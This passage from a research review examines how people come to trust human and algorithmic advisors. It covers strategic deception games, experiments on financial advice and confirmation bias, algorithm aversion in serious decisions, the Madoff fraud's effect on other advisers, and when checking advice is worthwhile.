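Many advisors have no hidden aim, and a judge who treated them all as possible opponents would miss good advice. If 99% of advisors are friends, a judge who learns nothing about an advisor's loyalty should be 99% sure that the advisor is a friend. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, four in five advisors were opponents, far more than is normal. A judge who ignored a truthful message in the fifth round gave up 125 of the 500 points available. Suspicion is worth that loss only if opponents are reasonably common.

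An advisor also has to be able to plan in order to earn trust and then mislead. The admissions model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments was a fixed formula and could not save its bad advice for an important case. But the owner of a system can have motives that the system lacks. Schottmüller points out that search engine operators, like financial advisors, may earn money when people buy particular products. He argues that removing such payments would help, and that independent consumer organisations can give useful advice because they don't receive them. Removing payments doesn't work for a political advisor whose "bonus" is seeing a favourite policy adopted.

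Judges are safer when they can check advice, especially before they act on it. Ettinger and Jehiel's judges discovered every lie, but only after acting on it, which was too late for the round that counted most. A check before acting reduces what an enemy can gain. If the judge catches half of all lies in time, the enemy gains half as much from a lie on average but still loses its whole reputation. The stakes then have to be twice as high before lying is worthwhile. Such checks work poorly against deniable lies, because even good advice sometimes turns out badly.

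An advisor with many clients has more to lose if those clients compare notes, since one exposed lie can end every relationship at once. Shared records also help a new client who has asked only about trivial matters, because they show how the advisor answered other clients on important ones. If an enemy would have misled each of twenty such clients with probability one half, twenty honest answers are very strong evidence of loyalty.

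This protection fails if the advisor can tell which client is worth betraying and treats the others well. It also fails if the advisor misleads everyone at the same time, because the clients will all have acted on the advice before they compare notes.

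## Whether trust carries over to consequential decisions

In Sobel's game, an enemy tells the truth about small matters and lies about a large one. An honest advisor can also do well on small matters and fail on a large one, because the advisor is better at easy questions than at hard ones. For example, a client who has had good answers about everyday budgeting might ask the same advisor how to invest a pension. The new question is harder, so the client is less able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and a wrong answer would cost far more. Difficulty and stakes usually rise together, but the experiments closest to this situation vary only one or the other.

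### From easy questions to hard ones

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, tested how advice on easy topics affects trust in an adviser who also advises on hard ones. In videos, two actors playing financial advisers gave 1,274 Australian participants opposite recommendations on four topics. On each topic, only one adviser was right, and participants chose which to follow. On credit card debt, for example, the right advice was to pay off the debt with an inheritance, and the wrong advice was to put the money in a savings account. Each correct choice earned one entry in a draw for A$50. Participants did not learn which advice was right until the end of the survey.

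Two of the topics, paying off debt and merging retirement accounts, were easy, because most people in an earlier test could tell good advice about them from bad. The hard topics were the fees on index funds, which copy a stock market index, and spreading money over many shares. In the earlier test, almost half mistook the bad advice on fees for good.

After the four choices, participants compared the two advisers on trustworthiness, competence and other qualities. When the easy topics came first and last, participants judged advisers who were right on only the two easy topics to be as trustworthy, competent and professional as advisers who were right every time. Advisers who were right on only the two hard topics earned less trust than any others except those who were always wrong.

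Unbiased clients could produce both of these results. A client who can't judge the hard answers has only the easy ones to go on. Suppose a good adviser gets 99% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, while a poor adviser gets 90% and 50% right. Ten right answers to easy questions multiply the odds that the adviser is good by about 2.6, roughly as much as two right answers to hard questions would. A single wrong answer to an easy question divides the odds by ten. Clients therefore have good reason to drop an adviser who gets an easy question wrong, but much less reason to trust one on hard questions for getting easy ones right.

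The effect of first impressions is clearer among advisers who had the same score but earned it in a different order. Some were right on one easy topic and one hard one, and wrong on the other two. Participants rated them higher if they got the first, easy topic right than if they got it wrong and made up for it later. The published version of the study, *First Impressions Matter*, reports that participants also chose to follow advisers more often when the good advice came before the bad.

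An adviser could earn trust with safe advice on simple subjects, then exploit it when the decisions are consequential. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice*, Hazel Bateman says the study shows such manipulation is possible, not that it happens.

### Taking unclear advice as good advice

In a follow-up, *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) asked what clients do with advice they can't judge. They used a model by the economists Roland Fryer, Philipp Harms and Matthew Jackson, in which an adviser is either good or bad. They assumed that a good adviser is right 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. Each piece of advice that the client recognises as right then triples the odds that the adviser is good, and each one recognised as wrong cuts those odds to a third.

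A client who can't tell whether advice is right should not change their estimate of the odds that the adviser is good. A client with confirmation bias instead counts the advice as right if they already think the adviser is probably good, and as wrong if they think the adviser is probably bad. The table applies these rules to a client who starts out undecided and then hears five pieces of advice.

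| Advice | Chance the adviser is good, if the client ignores unclear advice | Chance the adviser is good, if the client has confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clearly right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unclear | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Unclear | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Unclear | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Clearly wrong | 0.50 | 0.96 |

After one right answer and three unclear ones, the biased client is almost certain that the adviser is good, even though all three unclear answers may have been wrong. An obvious mistake then does little to lower the client's trust. Leong and Zaki's version of confirmation bias reduces the effect of evidence against the adviser, whereas this one lets trust grow from answers that give no evidence either way.

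The follow-up had 2,003 participants and used the same four topics. Agnew and colleagues estimate that 63% of participants treated unclear advice in the biased way. Allowing for such people improved the model's predictions, including those for 100 participants whose answers the researchers had set aside as a test. The 63% is less certain than the existence of the bias, because the researchers had only four choices from each person, plus whether that person would pay for more advice. They had to infer from these both which topics the person found unclear and how the person dealt with them. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that people may also take unclear advice as only partial confirmation, which the model doesn't allow for.

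First impressions did not determine most choices. Every adviser in the follow-up was right exactly twice, so one who started well was right on only one of the other three topics. A client who stayed loyal to that adviser would have chosen wrongly on the other two. But participants chose the right advice 79% of the time overall and 64% of the time on index fund fees, the hardest topic. The design also made loyalty lead to more wrong choices than it normally would, since a good start usually makes later good advice more likely.

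Clients were at risk for two separate reasons. People with less financial knowledge or weaker numerical skills found more of the topics unclear, and impulsive people were more likely to treat unclear advice as confirmation of what they already thought. Only about 18% of participants found all four topics clear, and another 22% had trouble only with fund fees. In a summary of work with the same number of participants, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues describe those most likely to pay a poor adviser as younger, more trusting, more impulsive, less financially literate and less numerate.

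The monetary cost of the bias is much harder to estimate. Agnew and colleagues estimate that participants would pay $1,722 more for an hour with the adviser they preferred, but the 95% credible interval runs from $189 to $4,639. The highest fee in the survey was $750, so much of that range is extrapolation, and participants did not have to pay the fees.

People can also form a first impression before they hear any advice. In the follow-up, participants chose the adviser with a professional certificate 52% of the time, although certified advisers were no more accurate. The certificate made about twice as much difference on the hard topics as on the easy ones. People aren't good at telling which certificates to believe. In the tests before the first experiment, they rated an invented title, "Master Financial Planner", above all but one of the real qualifications.

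### When the consequences are more serious

If two advisors differ only in accuracy, the stakes shouldn't affect which one a person prefers. An algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time is a better choice than a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time, whether the prize is €4 or €4,000.

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) gave 143 German students a choice with these odds. Each student imagined running a business that provided one of six services, rated how serious the situation was from 0 to 10, and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out the service. Students then drew a card to see whether the service had succeeded, and earned €4 if it had.

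| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

Across the three most serious services, 51% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 71% for the other three. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014), but with so few students, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected students to think harder about serious decisions and so pay more attention to the odds.

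The imagined decisions became more serious, but the students had the same €4 at stake in every case. Choosing the human experts cost them an average of 40 cents whether the imagined customer was a patient or a cook. Some may have given up the 40 cents to express a view about which decisions machines should make. The students also saw only a stated success rate, not a track record, so the experiment can't show whether trust earned on small decisions carries over to large ones.

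In a 2022 experiment with 218 people, Saragih and Morrison found the opposite effect. They presented hypothetical choices about taxi routes, films, restaurants, medical treatment, savings and escape from a bush fire. In each case, they described the algorithm's past performance as equal to a human expert's, above average or far better. Participants rated how important the decision was and how likely they were to take the algorithm's advice over the expert's. Participants were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when its past performance was better and when the decision mattered more. The importance of the decision increased their willingness most when the algorithm's past performance was far better than the expert's.

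The size of the algorithm's advantage might explain why the two results differ. People may want a wide margin before they let an algorithm make a serious decision, and 70% against 60% may not have been wide enough. But the experiments used different scenarios and measured different things. Saragih and Morrison asked people what they would probably do, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Filiz and colleagues paid participants for results, though the patients and passengers were still imaginary. Earlier work doesn't settle the matter. Filiz and colleagues cite an experiment by Renier and colleagues in which the size of the consequences, such as wrongly losing a loan or a job contract, had no effect on algorithm aversion.

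None of these experiments on difficulty or seriousness lets people gain experience with an advisor and then raises the amount of real money they could lose. Researchers could show everyone the same fifty answers from an algorithm, then offer one group €4 and another €400 for the next correct decision. If the scenario stayed the same, any difference between the groups would come from the money.

### Clients of real financial advisers

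People who consult a financial adviser about their savings have much more at stake than participants in an experiment, but they still often can't tell whether the advice is good. Agnew and colleagues' 2014 paper cites a study in which the Australian financial regulator recruited consumers to report on meetings with advisers. Over 80% said they trusted the adviser they had met, but by the regulator's assessment only 5% had received good advice. In a study by Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, people who had visited advisers for the research were mostly willing to use them for their own investments, even though they knew that much of the advice had been biased. These studies show that trust can survive poor advice on important matters, but neither had a comparison group, so they don't show what produced that trust.

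The exposure of Bernard Madoff's fraud in December 2008 gave researchers a better comparison. Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, had been running a huge Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, studied how the fraud affected other advisers, who had done nothing wrong. They used court documents listing the names and addresses of more than 10,000 victims to measure how concentrated the victims were in each area. They then compared changes in the money held by advisers with clients in heavily affected areas to changes for advisers with clients in less affected areas.

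Advisers lost 4.9% of the money they managed, relative to others, for each standard deviation of additional exposure to the Madoff fraud. They were also over 40% more likely to close. Bank branches in areas with more victims gained about 4% in deposits, which suggests people were moving their savings somewhere safer. Gurun and colleagues estimate total withdrawals at about $363 billion. The victims' own losses account for less than 5% of that, so most of the money came from people who had lost nothing to Madoff.

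The fraud came to light during a financial crisis, and Madoff's victims tended to be older and wealthier than average, so they and their neighbours might have become more cautious anyway. Gurun and colleagues allowed for local changes in house prices and compared areas with similar wealth, age and religious composition. They also checked that money in the affected areas had not been moving differently before the fraud was revealed. These checks make the fraud the most likely cause, though they can't rule out every difference between the areas.

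The withdrawals could have followed from a small loss of trust. Suppose an investor expects an adviser to earn 3 percentage points a year more than a bank account, but sees a 2% chance each year that the adviser will steal everything. The adviser is still better than the bank by about 1 point a year. If the fraud raises the investor's estimate of that chance to 4%, the bank becomes the better choice. The investor would then move all the money, despite still thinking the adviser is 96% likely to be honest.

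Gurun and colleagues found no sign that the money returned within four years. Investors may still have distrusted advisers, or they may have seen no reason to move their savings again.

Clients withdrew less money from advisers who also offered services such as financial planning. Gurun and colleagues conclude that personal contact builds trust and so protects an adviser when trust in the industry falls. But clients with a whole financial plan may also have stayed because leaving was more trouble, or because they were more loyal from the start.

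Madoff's fraud was one man's dishonesty, and the people who reacted were mostly clients of other advisers. Their reaction is different from a client's response to an honest mistake by a trusted adviser. The closest case Gurun and colleagues mention is a 2007 study by Choi and Kahan, in which investors withdrew substantial sums from mutual funds implicated in a trading scandal. That case also involved misconduct, so it doesn't show how patient people with large sums at stake are with ordinary errors.

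### Checks, second opinions and shared responsibility

When a mistake would be costly, people can do more than accept or reject advice. They can check it first, and whether a check is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as on trust:

smallest loss worth checking for = cost of the check / (chance that the advice is wrong × share of errors the check would catch)

Suppose a check takes €5 worth of time and catches 80% of wrong answers. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, the check is worthwhile when a wrong answer would cost more than €125. If a good record raises the expected accuracy to 99%, the threshold rises to €625. A longer good record therefore lets the judge follow the advisor unchecked on decisions with more at stake, but some will always be important enough to check.

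A person who follows advice about a €50 purchase but checks advice about a €50,000 mortgage may trust the advisor equally in both cases. If an experiment records only whether the person accepted the advice immediately, the check would look like a loss of trust. People also can't always check advice before they decide, and checking is harder in an emergency like the one staged with the evacuation robot.

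People also analyze information more critically when they are more accountable for the result, according to earlier research cited by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They note that people are likely to be told an advisor's accuracy rate. Accountability could therefore help an advisor with a strong record and hurt one with a weak record.

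A judge can check advice without any expertise by getting a second opinion. If two advisors are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently, they agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right in almost 99% of cases. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, and the judge knows to look further. But a judge who asks two AI systems that rely on the same faulty source may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

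Responsibility affects people's choice of advisor for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Someone who follows a doctor's or lawyer's advice can say afterwards that they relied on an expert, and may fear that "the computer told me to" will sound worse. This might explain some of the preference for humans in Filiz and colleagues' serious scenarios, although they did not test it. A manager might instead prefer an algorithm so that it takes the blame for an unpopular decision. *Blame the Machine?* reports an experiment designed to detect this motive, in which 288 highly educated German residents considered either promoting or dismissing staff. Managers who wanted only the most accurate forecast would have no extra reason to use an algorithm for the dismissals.

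Rules that require human review make behaviour at work even harder to interpret. Suppose a hospital requires a doctor to approve every recommendation from an AI system, and doctors approve 95% of them. The doctors may be checking each one carefully and usually agreeing, or they may be approving them without reading them. Researchers could tell the difference by measuring how long doctors spend on each recommendation and how often they catch errors planted in simulated cases.

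### Why continued use does not prove trust

An AI assistant can be worth using even if people don't trust it much, provided they can check its answers easily. So people who keep using one after it has made mistakes may not have regained their trust in it.

Suppose a task takes 30 minutes without help, and checking the assistant's answer takes 5 minutes. If the answer is wrong, the user does the task from scratch. An assistant that is right 90% of the time reduces the average time to 8 minutes. If a series of errors lowers the user's estimate of its accuracy to 60%, the time they expect to spend rises to 17 minutes, still well under 30. Asking the assistant saves time on average as long as it is right more than one time in six. Trust could therefore fall a long way without changing how often the person uses the assistant.

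Someone who often uses an assistant might never let it decide anything important. Counts of users or questions include both answers that people check and answers they follow without checking, and only the second kind requires much trust. Habit, an employer's instructions or the lack of an alternative can also keep people using an assistant they rate poorly. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed the advice of assistants they did not consider reliable.

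Researchers would learn more from whether people check less as they gain experience, and whether they start asking about matters they can't check themselves. Such a change could still be a mistake, since people may carry expectations from easy tasks over to hard ones, as participants did between tasks in Biswas and colleagues' experiment. To measure trust directly, researchers could let people use an assistant for several weeks, with feedback on its answers, and then give them a decision worth a substantial sum. Before deciding, participants could pay for an independent check of the advice. The most they would pay, compared with what they could lose, would show how likely they thought the advice was to be wrong.
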